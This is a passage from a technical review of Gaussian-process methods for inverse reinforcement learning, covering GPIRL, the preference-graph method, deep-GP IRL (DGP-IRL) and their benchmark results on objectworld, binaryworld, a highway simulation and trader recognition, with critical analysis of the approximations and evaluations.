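*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) kept the MaxEnt likelihood but replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more demonstrations to match it. Both performed well with distractors, though the network overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew.

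Wulfmeier and colleagues also report that a successor to FIRL, from Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), performed about as well as GPIRL on this benchmark. Like FIRL, it joins features with "and", but it learns the combinations with a Bayesian model. So the form of FIRL's features probably didn't cause its poor results, and objectworld can be solved without a Gaussian process.

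Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) reported the least favourable results in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the original code and settings. They were testing their own extension, which learns how random the expert is in each state as well as the reward. With continuous features, GPIRL clearly beat linear MaxEnt when there were more than eight demonstrations but was comparable to it when there were eight or fewer. With discrete features and fewer than 32 demonstrations, linear MaxEnt with the extension did better than GPIRL.

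Bui and colleagues also found that their extension significantly improved GPIRL with up to 16 demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that GPIRL matches the true reward at 16, which would leave almost no error to remove. Different scoring methods may be part of the reason. Bui and colleagues compute policies in new environments from both the learned reward and the learned randomness. If they score those random policies directly, instead of the optimal deterministic ones, GPIRL would have a positive EVD even with a perfect reward.

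### Driving fast, but not near police

On the simulated highway, all other vehicles move at one constant speed, and the agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Each of the other vehicles is a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features give the agent's speed and lane, and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each type ahead and behind, both in particular lanes and overall.

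The true reward is the police rule from the opening section. Levine and colleagues also tried a rule that applies the same speed limit in the rightmost lane instead of near police, and got similar results.

The algorithms learned from between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each. With discrete features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training roads but much better on new roads. With continuous features, for which GPIRL used its warped kernel, the linear methods had trouble even on the training roads.

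A reward based on the wrong features can still work well on one road. Suppose that on the training road a motorcycle happens to be just ahead of every police car. A penalty for being "fast and close to a motorcycle" then makes the agent slow down in nearly all the right places, so its EVD is low. On a new road, where the vehicles are in different positions, the same penalty makes the agent slow down for harmless motorcycles and speed past the police. Levine and colleagues interpret the gap between training and transfer as a sign that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward for one road but expressed it in terms of the wrong features. On this reading, GPIRL's low transfer error suggests that it had found the right features, but the evidence is indirect because the EVD depends on the policy and not on the kernel's weights.

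Later results disagree most with the original on the highway test. When Bui and colleagues repeated it with continuous features, GPIRL, linear MaxEnt and the extended versions of both performed comparably on new roads. On the training roads, the extended linear method generally did better than GPIRL. One possible cause is that the search with the warped kernel stopped at a poor local optimum, which could give weight to the wrong features and remove GPIRL's advantage on new roads.

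Jin and colleagues found that GPIRL outperformed the linear methods on a highway 32 car-lengths long, half the length of the original, but they reported scores only for the training roads, so their results do not settle the matter. Until someone explains the difference, the highway results are weaker evidence that GPIRL finds the right features than the grid results are.

### Simulated experts and a human driver

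Levine and colleagues drew their synthetic demonstrations from the MaxEnt policy for the true reward, so the simulated experts made mistakes in exactly the way that GPIRL assumes. This gave GPIRL an advantage over FIRL, which assumes that the expert makes no mistakes. Linear MaxEnt has the same model of the expert as GPIRL, so comparing those two is a fairer test of the Gaussian-process reward.

Levine and colleagues also collected 2 to 16 human demonstrations of the police task to see whether the results depended on simulated experts. GPIRL again learned a more accurate reward than the earlier methods and performed about as well as it had with synthetic demonstrations. The researchers conclude that the MaxEnt model describes human mistakes reasonably well.

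This evidence is useful but limited. The researchers could compute an EVD only because the human driver was trying to follow a rule they had chosen. The demonstrations therefore contain real human errors but not a person's own preferences, which might depend on things that none of the features measure. The similar scores show that the human mistakes did little damage in this task, but not that people make mistakes in the way the model predicts.

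The scores for human and synthetic demonstrations may not be directly comparable. According to the poster, the EVD for human demonstrations uses the noisy MaxEnt policy for the true reward as its baseline. That policy earns less than the optimal one, so the same learned reward gets a lower EVD than it would under the standard definition. If the synthetic scores use the optimal policy, the human results look somewhat better than they should.

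Wulfmeier and colleagues separately tested GPIRL on objectworld with a simulated expert that followed the optimal policy, except that 30% of its actions were random. GPIRL's MaxEnt model assumes that experts seldom make serious mistakes, but this one made serious and harmless mistakes equally often. GPIRL still learned a good reward from few demonstrations, so its success on objectworld does not require an expert who makes mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

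### Features that already contain the answer

Both worlds are small and discrete, and the algorithms receive the exact transition probabilities and every feature that the true reward depends on. GPIRL still has to learn which distances matter and where the thresholds lie. Wulfmeier and colleagues call the objectworld features optimal because the rule for the true reward uses them directly. When they gave a larger version of their network only the objects' positions, so that it had to work out the distances itself, it needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

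Even complete features are not enough to recover the reward if similar states have very different rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues built a second grid, called binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue and a cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one red cell to blue can turn a positive reward into a negative one, while two blocks that differ in eight of the nine cells can both have a positive reward.

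GPIRL's kernel assumes instead that states with similar features have similar rewards. GPIRL recovered the correct reward for some of the colour patterns in the demonstrations, but its predictions for new patterns were inaccurate and its reward map was too smooth. To do well, it needed enough demonstrations to estimate the reward for all 512 patterns. Objectworld suits the kernel much better because, as Jin and colleagues point out, states with the same reward cluster together, apart from the others, when plotted by the two relevant distances.

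## What changes when actions are treated as preferences?

GPIRL assigns a probability to every action the expert takes. The preference-graph method of Qiao and Beling uses each action only as evidence that the expert preferred it to the other actions available in that state. It infers these preferences from demonstrations, whereas *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns a reward from people's answers to explicit questions. Using comparisons makes the reward easier to compute but discards how often the expert chose each action.

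### A Gaussian prior and a perfect expert

Qiao and Beling begin with a finite set of states in which the observer knows the expert's action everywhere. The list of rewards r, one per state, has a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ. An observed action has likelihood 1 if no other action has a higher Q, and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities, and the MAP estimate solves

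minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to (Pₑ − Pₐ)(I − γPₑ)⁻¹ r > 0 for every alternative action a, with upper and lower limits on r.

This is a convex quadratic program, with a bowl-shaped objective and linear constraints, so a standard solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Qiao and Beling choose the reward closest to the prior mean, with distance measured by Σ, whereas Ng and Russell picked the one with the widest gap.

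The result depends heavily on that mean. If μ is zero, the program shrinks the rewards as close to zero as the solver allows, because scaling down a valid reward keeps it valid and lowers the objective. Suppose instead that an expert picks A over B, while the prior means are 0 for A and 1 for B, with independent variances of 1. The closest permitted rewards are 0.5 for both, up to the strict inequality, which makes the expert practically indifferent. The solution always lies at the edge of the permitted set like this unless the prior mean already explains the behaviour. The analyst has to supply an informative mean or require a minimum gap.

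Qiao and Beling also show that asking the expert what to do in each state gives the same evidence about the reward as watching the expert pass through those states, because the two likelihoods differ only by a factor that does not involve r. The program still requires an action for every state. For states without an observed action, they suggest averaging the transition probabilities over all actions, an approach they call naive. Their Gaussian-process method is meant for the usual case, where observations are partial and inconsistent.

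### From actions to a preference graph

At each observed state, the method builds a two-layer graph, with the actions the expert took there in the top layer and the rest in the bottom layer. The expert strictly prefers every top action to every bottom action and regards the top actions as equally good. If a driver with five possible actions has both braked and kept speed in the same state, the graph contains six strict preferences and one tie.

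The reward depends on the action as well as the state. Each action has its own Gaussian process over the state features, independent of the others. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = rₐ(s) + γ Pₐ(s) (I − γPₑ)⁻¹ rₑ,

where rₐ(s) is the reward for that action in that state, Pₐ(s) is the list of next-state probabilities, and rₑ lists the rewards for the expert's own action in each observed state.

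For a strict preference of action u over action v, the likelihood is

Φ((Q(s, u) − Q(s, v)) / √2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Chu and Ghahramani had introduced a likelihood of this form in 2005 for learning to rank labels. It follows from adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of the two values, which gives their difference a noise variance of 2σ². A tie between u and u′ contributes exp(−½ (Q(s, u) − Q(s, u′))²), so the penalty grows with the square of the gap.

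With σ = 1, a gap of 0.2 in favour of u gives a 56% probability that u is preferred, and a gap of 2 gives 92%. MaxEnt gives similar figures, 55% and 88%. The models differ more over serious mistakes. If the expert's action is worse than the alternative by 5, MaxEnt gives it a probability of 0.7% and the Gaussian model 0.02%. A single serious mistake can therefore distort the learned reward more under the Gaussian model, unless the fit raises σ and so treats every preference as noisier.

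The MAP reward minimises

U(r) = ½ Σ rₐᵀ Kₐ⁻¹ rₐ − Σ log Φ(z) + ½ Σ (gap in each tie)²,

where the sums run over actions, strict preferences and ties, and z is the scaled gap inside Φ.

### Differences from GPIRL

| | GPIRL | Preference-graph method |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Takes better actions exponentially more often | Prefers observed actions to all others, with Gaussian noise |
| Reward | One function of the state | One function of the state for each action |
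| Rewards for a fixed kernel | No guarantee of a single optimum | Convex problem with a single optimum |
| Learning the kernel | Maximises over rewards and kernel together | Averages over rewards approximately |
| Kernel | One weight per feature | One scale per action |

The convexity comes from holding the expert's policy fixed. With Pₑ given, every Q is a linear function of the rewards, and both −log Φ and the squared penalty are convex functions of linear quantities. Qiao extends these results in *Machine Approaches to Epistemic Learning with Application to Decision Strategy Recognition*. In GPIRL, V is a soft maximum and therefore a curved function of the rewards. It enters the log-likelihood with both signs, because Q contains the value of the next state, so the log-likelihood may have more than one peak. The preference-graph method also avoids GPIRL's repeated planning, but fitting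 it doesn't involve computing how an agent that optimised the learned reward would behave.

In the earlier example, an expert chose A nine times and B once, and GPIRL estimated a gap of 1.54 between their rewards. The preference graph puts both actions in the top layer, so they tie and the estimated gap is zero. *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2015) puts only the most frequent actions in the top layer. With prior variances and σ equal to 1, this gives A a lead of 0.72, whether the expert chose A once out of one or nine times out of ten. Both rules discard information about choice frequencies that the MaxEnt likelihood uses.

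The method also counts some evidence several times. A single choice among five actions produces four strict preferences, which the likelihood treats as independent. If all five actions are equally good, the likelihood gives each choice a probability of (½)⁴ = 1/16, when the true probability is 1/5. The product therefore isn't a probability distribution over the expert's choices, and it can overstate how much each choice reveals.

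The two methods also treat avoided states differently. GPIRL lowers the reward of a state when the expert could have gone there and did not. Qiao and Beling's transition matrices cover only observed states, so an avoided state has no reward in the fit. If a driver never turns into a certain street, their method lowers the reward for turning, not the reward for being in the street. What it learned about turning would be of little use on a new map where the same street lies straight ahead.

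The separate processes also mean that the method must learn a preference common to several actions, such as a dislike of being near police, separately for each action. Their kernels cannot tell relevant features from distractors, because all features share one scale. (The papers print the kernel's exponent without a minus sign, but Yang and colleagues describe a covariance that decreases with distance.)

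### Averaging over the rewards

To choose the kernel scales and the noise levels, Qiao and Beling maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the preferences averaged over all rewards the prior allows. The integral has no closed form here either. They use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the logarithm of the integrand with a quadratic that matches its height and curvature at the peak. The integrand then becomes a Gaussian, whose integral is known, and the score is

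log P(preferences | θ) ≈ −U(r̂) − ½ log |I + KΠ|,

where r̂ is the MAP reward, K combines the covariance matrices of all actions, and Π is the curvature of the likelihood part of U at r̂. The algorithm alternates between the two levels. It finds r̂ for the current hyperparameters with Newton's method, then adjusts the hyperparameters by gradient ascent. Only the search for r̂ is convex, so the kernel can still settle at a local optimum.

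For a single preference of A over B, with unit variances as before, the true average is exactly 0.5 by symmetry. The Laplace approximation gives 0.496.

This score has an upper limit, whereas GPIRL's would rise without limit if it had no hyperparameter prior. The determinant of K in the Gaussian-process prior cancels the same determinant in the width of the peak, and what remains cannot exceed zero because U is never negative and |I + KΠ| is never below 1.

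The average is also higher for a kernel that separates states when the expert behaves differently in them. Suppose the expert prefers A in one state and B in another, and each choice ends the task. The average is 0.25 if the rewards for an action in the two states are uncorrelated, and 0.18 if their correlation is 0.9. If the expert instead prefers A in both states, the correlated kernel has the higher average, 0.32 against 0.25. These values are exact, and they rank the kernels correctly without a penalty on the hyperparameters.

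A Gaussian may approximate the posterior over rewards poorly even with a large data set. Each new state adds an unknown reward for every action, and repeated observations at a state add no new comparisons, so the posterior over any one reward may remain lopsided. Qiao and Beling expect the approximation to improve as data accumulate, which would hold if the number of unknowns stayed fixed.

### A gridworld and an underpowered car

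Qiao and Beling tested both their methods on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal square, sometimes around obstacles. The agent's moves succeed 65% of the time, go astray 20% of the time and fail 15% of the time. They compared their methods only with Ng and Russell's linear method from 2000.

When given the expert's complete policy, all three algorithms found rewards whose optimal policy matched it. Qiao and Beling then measured how long ordinary reinforcement learning took to find a policy from each learned reward, averaged over 50 simulations.

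| Grid | Linear method | Quadratic program | Preference-graph method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.61 s | 2.06 s | 1.20 s |
| 20 × 20 | 20.05 s | 15.75 s | 9.32 s |
| 30 × 30 | 75.12 s | 64.30 s | 35.11 s |

The preference-graph reward cut the time by slightly more than half on every grid. These times exclude learning the reward, so they don't show that the method is faster overall. Qiao and Beling suspect that their rewards give the agent extra feedback along the way. An action-dependent reward can do this by giving credit for the expert's move immediately, so that the agent has little need to plan ahead. The log-policy reward discussed earlier is the extreme case. A reward that only encodes the expert's habits can therefore also make planning fast.

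The test with partial observations is more informative. Each algorithm learned a reward from a limited number of paths, and an agent then used that reward in 1,000 new problems with random starting squares. Qiao and Beling counted how often the agent reached the expert's goal. The preference-graph method succeeded more often than the linear one, especially with few observations, and its results varied less.

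This shows an advantage over a weak baseline. Ng and Russell's basic formulation takes a complete policy as input and does not model a noisy expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, linear MaxEnt, and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL were all available for comparison by 2011, and Qiao and Beling cite the first and last. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell from the test how much of the benefit comes from the Gaussian process and how much from handling incomplete data.

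In the second task, a car too weak to climb out of a valley must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. The features are position and velocity, divided into 60 or 120 discrete states, and the method received the expert's actions for only half of them. Agents trained on the predicted reward escaped in about as many steps as agents trained on the true one. The kernel therefore extended the reward to the unobserved states well enough to control the car, though Qiao and Beling did not test a competing method on this task. With two features and half the states observed, many unobserved states probably had observed neighbours, so the task tests interpolation more than prediction in unfamiliar regions.

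Both experiments assume known transition probabilities. Qiao and Lin (2021), in *Gaussian processes non-linear inverse reinforcement learning*, combine the Gaussian process and preference graphs with a method that learns the dynamics at the same time as the reward. They report better results than prevailing IRL algorithms from fewer demonstrations, in both discrete and continuous state spaces. Joint learning removes the need for known transition probabilities, which are seldom available in real problems, but errors in the learned dynamics can then cause errors in the reward, because every Q depends on both.

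### Using rewards to recognise decision-makers

Qiao and Beling then used learned rewards to tell agents apart. They fitted a reward to each agent's behaviour and passed the reward values to an ordinary clustering or classification algorithm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) later addressed the same problem in adversarial settings, where knowing the other side's strategy could be an advantage.

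Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, simulated 400 agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Half had noisy versions of one reward function and half had noisy versions of another. Each observed path lasted at most six steps, often too short to reach a destination. The score below is normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the true groups and 1 if they match exactly.

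| Paths per agent | 4 | 8 | 16 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-graph rewards | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Rewards from Abbeel and Ng's projection method | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Discounted feature totals | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Raw states and actions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Four short paths were too few for any method to separate the agents. With 16 paths, the preference-graph rewards separated most of them, while the alternatives still showed almost no separation. The rewards take the transition probabilities into account, so two agents who pass through different squares on the way to the same goal can have similar rewards.

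A second experiment shows that the reward need not be correct for this use. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Qiao and Beling simulated employers who followed one of three rules of thumb. Their decision model recorded only the position of an applicant who was the best so far, so it could not represent two of the rules, which depend on the history of earlier applicants. Rewards learned by Bayesian IRL still helped to distinguish employers who used the same rule with different settings. For one of the two rules the model could not represent, the learned rewards scored 0.72 after 11 interview sequences, while statistics of the raw actions scored 0.29. For the other, the action statistics did slightly better with 81 or more sequences.

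No reward in that model could be the true goal of such an employer. The fitted reward can still be used to recognize agents, because recognition only requires that similar agents get similar rewards, and those rewards can all be wrong in the same way. High recognition accuracy is therefore weak evidence that IRL has recovered what an agent wants.

The same caution applies to the largest application, to algorithmic traders. Regulators want to recognise trading strategies in order to detect fraud and design policy. Yang and colleagues used a month of order records for E-Mini S&P 500 futures and described the market by five variables with three levels each, which makes 243 states. Four variables measured the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different prices, and the fifth was the trader's own position. They took 80 samples from each of the ten largest accounts and trained a classifier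 to tell every pair of accounts apart. Accuracy averaged 96.5% with preference-graph rewards and 60.4% with linear IRL, where guessing would give 50%. (Their conclusion gives the improvement as 6%, which does not match these results.)

The comparison favours the preference-graph method for a reason unrelated to Gaussian processes. Linear IRL describes a trader with one number per state, whereas the preference-graph method uses one for every combination of state and action, so it can record which orders an account habitually places. Yang and colleagues did not run the classifier on plain order frequencies, so the extra accuracy may come from keeping the actions rather than from inferring a reward. The 96.5% accuracy may also be too high an estimate for new trading days. The samples appear to be two-hour windows, some of which overlap by an hour, and a random split can put overlapping windows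 in both the training and test sets.

Yang and colleagues also grouped the ten accounts by type. They judged three to be opportunistic traders and the others high-frequency traders, based on plots of volume and end-of-day positions. Clusters based on preference-graph rewards matched all ten judgements, while those from linear IRL misplaced one of the opportunistic accounts. The two methods gave identical groupings on a second set of ten accounts, so the preference-graph method's advantage on this task comes from one account.

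## What do deep Gaussian processes add?

GPIRL assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. Binary world, the red and blue grid from Wulfmeier and colleagues, breaks that assumption. A cell's reward there is +1 if its 3 × 3 block has exactly four blue cells, −1 if it has five, and 0 otherwise. DGP-IRL, Jin and colleagues' algorithm, can handle such a reward. It uses one layer of Gaussian processes to turn the given features into new ones, then models the reward as a Gaussian process over the new features.

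### One cell can reverse the reward

Of the 512 colour patterns, 126 have four blue cells, 126 have five, and the other 260 have a reward of zero. With a weight of 1 on every feature, two patterns that differ in one cell have a correlation of 0.61, even if their rewards are opposite, and two that differ in eight cells have a correlation of 0.02, even if their rewards are the same.

No set of ARD weights can fix this. Any two different four-blue patterns, E and F, differ in at least two cells, including one that is blue in F and red in E. Turning that cell blue in E gives a five-blue pattern, E′, which differs from E only in that cell. Under an ARD kernel, each further difference multiplies the correlation by a factor of at most 1, so E is at least as strongly correlated with E′, which has the opposite reward, as with F, which has the same one.

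More data does not help much either. E has nine neighbours that differ from it in a single cell, five with a reward of −1 and four with a reward of 0. If these nine rewards are the known ones and every weight is 1, the predicted reward for E is −0.77, when the true reward is +1. Suppose instead that only the reward of E is unknown and the other 511 are available. For yes-or-no features, the covariance matrix over all patterns is a product of nine 2 × 2 matrices, one per cell, so its inverse has a simple form. Without GPIRL's small noise term, the posterior mean at E is

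mean(E) = −Σ (−1)ʰ ρ(E, F) r(F), summing over all other patterns F,

where h is the number of cells in which E and F differ and ρ(E, F) is their correlation. A four-blue F differs from E in an even number of cells and has a reward of +1. A five-blue F differs in an odd number and has a reward of −1. Every nonzero term is therefore negative, whatever the weights. Very large weights bring the prediction up to about zero, which is the best this kernel can do for a pattern it has no data on.

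This explains why GPIRL needed enough demonstrations to estimate the reward of each of the 512 patterns separately. Choi and Kim's method, which had matched GPIRL on objectworld, also did poorly on binary world. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the method's "and" combinations would need a separate rule for each of the 512 patterns.

Yet the reward depends only on the number of blue cells. This count changes smoothly with the features, by 1 for each cell that changes colour. The reward is a jagged function of the count, but a model has to learn it for only ten possible counts. A model that learned the count first could apply what it learned from one pattern with four blue cells to every other pattern with four.

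### Two layers of Gaussian processes

In 2013, Damianou and Lawrence introduced deep Gaussian processes, in which the outputs of one Gaussian process are the inputs to the next. Damianou also helped develop DGP-IRL, which has two such layers with the MaxEnt likelihood on top.

Let X hold the observed features, with one row for each of N states. The model draws J latent features, each from its own Gaussian process over X, and collects them in a matrix B. It adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ to every entry of B, which gives the noisy copy D. The reward r comes from a further Gaussian process over the rows of D. Earlier sections used D for the demonstrations, which are called M here. The whole model is

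P(M, r, D, B | X) = P(M | r) P(r | D) P(D | B) P(B | X).

Both layers can use the squared-exponential kernel with ARD weights. The weights in the latent layer show which observed features affect the latent ones, and those in the reward layer show which latent features affect the reward. Relevance is therefore harder to interpret than in GPIRL. In binary world, nine similar weights in the latent layer would correctly show that all nine cells matter, but not that the reward depends on a count over the cells.

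Each layer has its own inducing points. In the latent layer, they have positions W in the original feature space and latent values V. In the reward layer, they have positions Z in the latent space and rewards u. K₁ is the covariance matrix among the points in W, and C₁ contains the covariances between all states and those points. K₂ and C₂ are the corresponding matrices for the reward layer, so C₂ depends on D.

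Jin and colleagues approximate the two layers differently. For the reward layer they use the deterministic training conditional, as in GPIRL, which gives r = C₂K₂⁻¹u with no leftover variance. For the latent layer they use the fully independent training conditional, which keeps the leftover variance of each state's latent features but ignores the leftover covariance between states. In the earlier example of a point one unit from a known value, the latent layer would keep the variance of 0.63 that the reward layer drops.

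### A bound in place of the evidence

To fit the model by the marginal likelihood, one would maximise the evidence

P(M | X) = ∫ P(M | r) P(r | D) P(D | B) P(B | X) dr dD dB.

As in GPIRL, the MaxEnt likelihood is not Gaussian in r. The second layer adds another obstacle because D appears inside the reward kernel, and therefore inside the inverse and determinant of a covariance matrix. The integral over D would thus have no closed form even if the likelihood were Gaussian. Jin and colleagues write that adding IRL to the latent structure makes existing inference methods for deep Gaussian processes intractable, so they develop a non-standard variational approximation.

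Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, any distribution q over the unknowns satisfies

log P(M | X) ≥ E[log P(M, unknowns | X) − log q(unknowns)],

where the expectation is over q. The closer q is to the true posterior, the tighter the bound. DGP-IRL uses a q with these factors:

| Unknown | Its distribution under q |
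|---|---|
| Rewards u at the inducing points | Point mass at û |
| Noisy latent features D | Point mass at D̂ = C₁K₁⁻¹V̂ |
| Latent values V at the inducing points | Gaussian with mean V̂ and covariance G for each latent feature |
| Latent features B | The model's own conditional distribution given V |

The conditional distribution of B appears in both the model and q, so it cancels. What remains is

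F = log P(M | r̂) + log N(û; 0, K₂) − KL(q(V) ‖ P(V)) − ½λ Σ tr(S + C₁K₁⁻¹GK₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ) + ½NJ log(λ/2π),

where r̂ = C₂K₂⁻¹û is the reward at every state, S is the diagonal matrix of leftover variances, and the sum runs over latent features.

As in GPIRL, the gradient of the likelihood term starts with the visit-count mismatch h. The chain rule propagates it from the rewards to û, and through D̂ to V̂. When an expert turns away from a state, training can therefore change that state's reward or move the state elsewhere in the latent space.

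The term log N(û; 0, K₂) is GPIRL's prior on the inducing rewards, now defined over latent positions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(V) is from its prior, and penalising it discourages an elaborate latent map. The trace term penalises uncertainty in the latent features, both what remains once V is given (S) and what comes from V itself (G). The noisy copy D makes this term easy to compute, because log P(D | B) is quadratic in B. The final term balances the trace term, and together they make the best noise variance 1/λ equal to the average uncertainty of the latent features.

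### Predicting a new state in two steps

DGP-IRL predicts the reward of a new state by applying the usual conditional mean twice. It computes the state's latent features from its observed features x, and then the reward from the latent features d:

d = c₁ᵀK₁⁻¹V̂

reward = c₂ᵀK₂⁻¹û,

where c₁ lists the covariances between x and the points in W, and c₂ those between d and the points in Z.

For the four-blue pattern E, suppose the latent feature is the number of blue cells minus 4.5. If the known latent values are those of E's nine neighbours and every weight is 0.1, the latent layer predicts a count of 4.1 for E, close to the true count of 4. If the reward layer has a weight of 4 and inducing points at counts of 3, 4, 5 and 6, with rewards of 0, +1, −1 and 0, it predicts a reward of +0.91 at 4.1. The single Gaussian process predicted −0.77 from the same nine neighbours.

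The example assumes that DGP-IRL has already learned the count. It has to learn the count from the demonstrated actions, and a different latent feature might fit the training map equally well.

The two steps also change the predictions for unfamiliar states. GPIRL's predicted reward returns to zero far from all inducing points. In DGP-IRL the latent features return to zero instead, and the reward is whatever the reward layer assigns to zero, which need not be moderate. If the latent feature in the example were the count minus 4, an unfamiliar state would get the top reward of +1, and the prediction wouldn't indicate that the state is unfamiliar.

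### Results on three benchmarks

On binary world, Jin and colleagues found that DGP-IRL and GPIRL performed about equally well on the training map, but the reward learned by DGP-IRL transferred clearly better to new maps. States with different rewards overlap in the original feature space but form separate groups in the learned latent space.

We would expect this difference between training and transfer if GPIRL had learned the patterns one by one. A separate reward for each pattern is enough on the training map, but a new map contains patterns that did not occur in training. If the colours are random, roughly 75% of the cells on a new 12 × 12 map have a pattern that was absent from a training map of the same size, compared with about 14% when both maps are 32 × 32. DGP-IRL's advantage should therefore be largest on small maps or with few demonstrations.

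Binary world is strong evidence for learning features but weaker evidence for learning them with a second Gaussian process, because the count is a linear function of the nine features. A single Gaussian process could represent the reward if its kernel had a full weight matrix with the same number in every entry. The squared distance between two patterns would then be proportional to the squared difference in their counts. A comparison with such a kernel would show how much of the gain depends on a nonlinear latent layer.

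Jin and colleagues' objectworld gives +1 to cells within 1 step of a red object and 3 steps of a blue one, −1 to other cells within 3 steps of a blue object, and 0 elsewhere. (The corresponding distances in the 2011 version were 2 and 3.) In Jin and colleagues' version, DGP-IRL performed better than GPIRL and the linear methods, and its reward map was less noisy than GPIRL's. The relevant distances are already among the features, so the improvement probably doesn't come from discovering new variables. But the latent layer can stretch a distance axis around a threshold and compress it elsewhere. GPIRL's warped kernel does something similar with one sigmoid per feature, while a latent Gaussian process can change the scale of an axis in several places.

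On the shortened highway, the car could drive at up to three times the speed of traffic instead of four. DGP-IRL again had the lowest EVD, and its policy was the least likely to speed near police. There are no scores for new roads, so it is unclear whether the latent features carry over to new traffic. Both worlds differ from those of Levine and colleagues, so the scores are comparable only within each paper. A lower EVD in the DGP-IRL experiments than in 2011 may reflect an easier task.

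### How Bayesian is the fit?

Jin and colleagues state that their framework "allows for approximate Bayesian treatment of the feature space and guards against overfitting", but their implementation uses point estimates for the rewards û and the latent features D̂. Only the latent values V have a distribution with nonzero variance, and the two-step prediction uses only its mean.

The width of that distribution also says little about the demonstrations. Maximising F over G gives

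G⁻¹ = K₁⁻¹ + λK₁⁻¹C₁ᵀC₁K₁⁻¹.

The expert's actions can affect G only through the hyperparameters, the noise level or the positions of the inducing points, whereas every state in the environment enters the formula through C₁. A larger map therefore makes the latent features look more certain, even if the expert has demonstrated nothing new. Suppose a single inducing point has prior variance 1, λ is 10, and 5 states have exactly its features. The variance of its latent value is then 1/51, or about 0.02. With 50 such states, it is 1/501, or about 0.002.

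G still affects the fit. When G is at its best value, F contains a penalty of ½ log |I + λK₁⁻¹C₁ᵀC₁| for each latent feature, which grows as the latent kernel becomes more flexible. The claim about overfitting therefore has some basis, but the uncertainty regularises the fit and does not measure what the demonstrations leave undetermined.

The point masses also mean that F is no longer strictly a lower bound on the log-evidence, because a point mass has an entropy of minus infinity, which a finite formula for F has to leave out. The log-evidence cannot exceed zero, but log N(û; 0, K₂) can rise without limit through the same collapse that GPIRL prevents with a prior on its hyperparameters, so the reward layer of DGP-IRL needs a similar safeguard.

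Making q wider is not enough if it treats the layers as independent. *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues, 2019) shows that the usual approximations then lose uncertainty even without point masses. In its example, each of three layers either keeps or reverses the sign of its input. The output has the right sign as long as the number of reversals is even, so a correct posterior would include several combinations. With independent layers, q can fit the data every time only if each layer is fixed to one option, because otherwise the number of reversals would sometimes be odd.

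Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also quantify the argument. To a first approximation, uncertainty in a layer's input adds to the output variance in proportion to the squared slope of the function. In the binary-world example, the reward falls by about 2.8 per blue cell at a count of 4.5, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in the latent feature would add about 0.57 to the standard deviation of the reward. An optimiser can improve the fit by removing that uncertainty. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues assume nearly noiseless observations, but demonstrations are noisier, so their argument does not prove that a less restricted version of DGP-IRL would collapse. The existing version is collapsed from the start because it uses point masses.

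The result is in effect a single Gaussian process with a transformed kernel. Losing the alternatives is harmless if they make the same predictions, as when the latent feature counts red cells instead of blue, but it matters if their predictions differ outside the demonstrations. In the earlier example, where a motorcycle was just ahead of every police car, one latent feature might measure closeness to police and another closeness to motorcycles, and the fit would keep only one. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues mention DGP-IRL as an application where a distribution over such alternatives would be useful.

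### Overfitting with a learned kernel

Deep kernel learning, which Wilson and colleagues named in 2016, replaces the latent Gaussian processes with a neural network g. Its kernel is k(g(x), g(x′)), and the network's weights are hyperparameters that one can fit by maximizing the marginal likelihood. Since DGP-IRL reduces the latent layer to a fixed map, the two approaches share some risks.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested whether the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting, as its supporters had claimed. They fitted a deep kernel, using a network with two hidden layers, to 200 points with a single input. It gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, while the same network trained without a Gaussian process overfitted less. Training from five random starts also led to different values of the marginal likelihood.

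Ober and colleagues explain this using the two terms of the marginal likelihood, data fit and complexity. If the kernel has an adjustable overall variance, the data-fit term always equals −N/2 at the optimum, where N is now the number of observations, so fitted kernels differ in marginal likelihood only through the complexity penalty. They argue that a flexible kernel lowers this penalty by correlating all the points, including those that should be independent. In their example, the fitted correlations were close to 1 everywhere. Training on small random batches reduced the problem, and a fully Bayesian treatment of the network avoided it.

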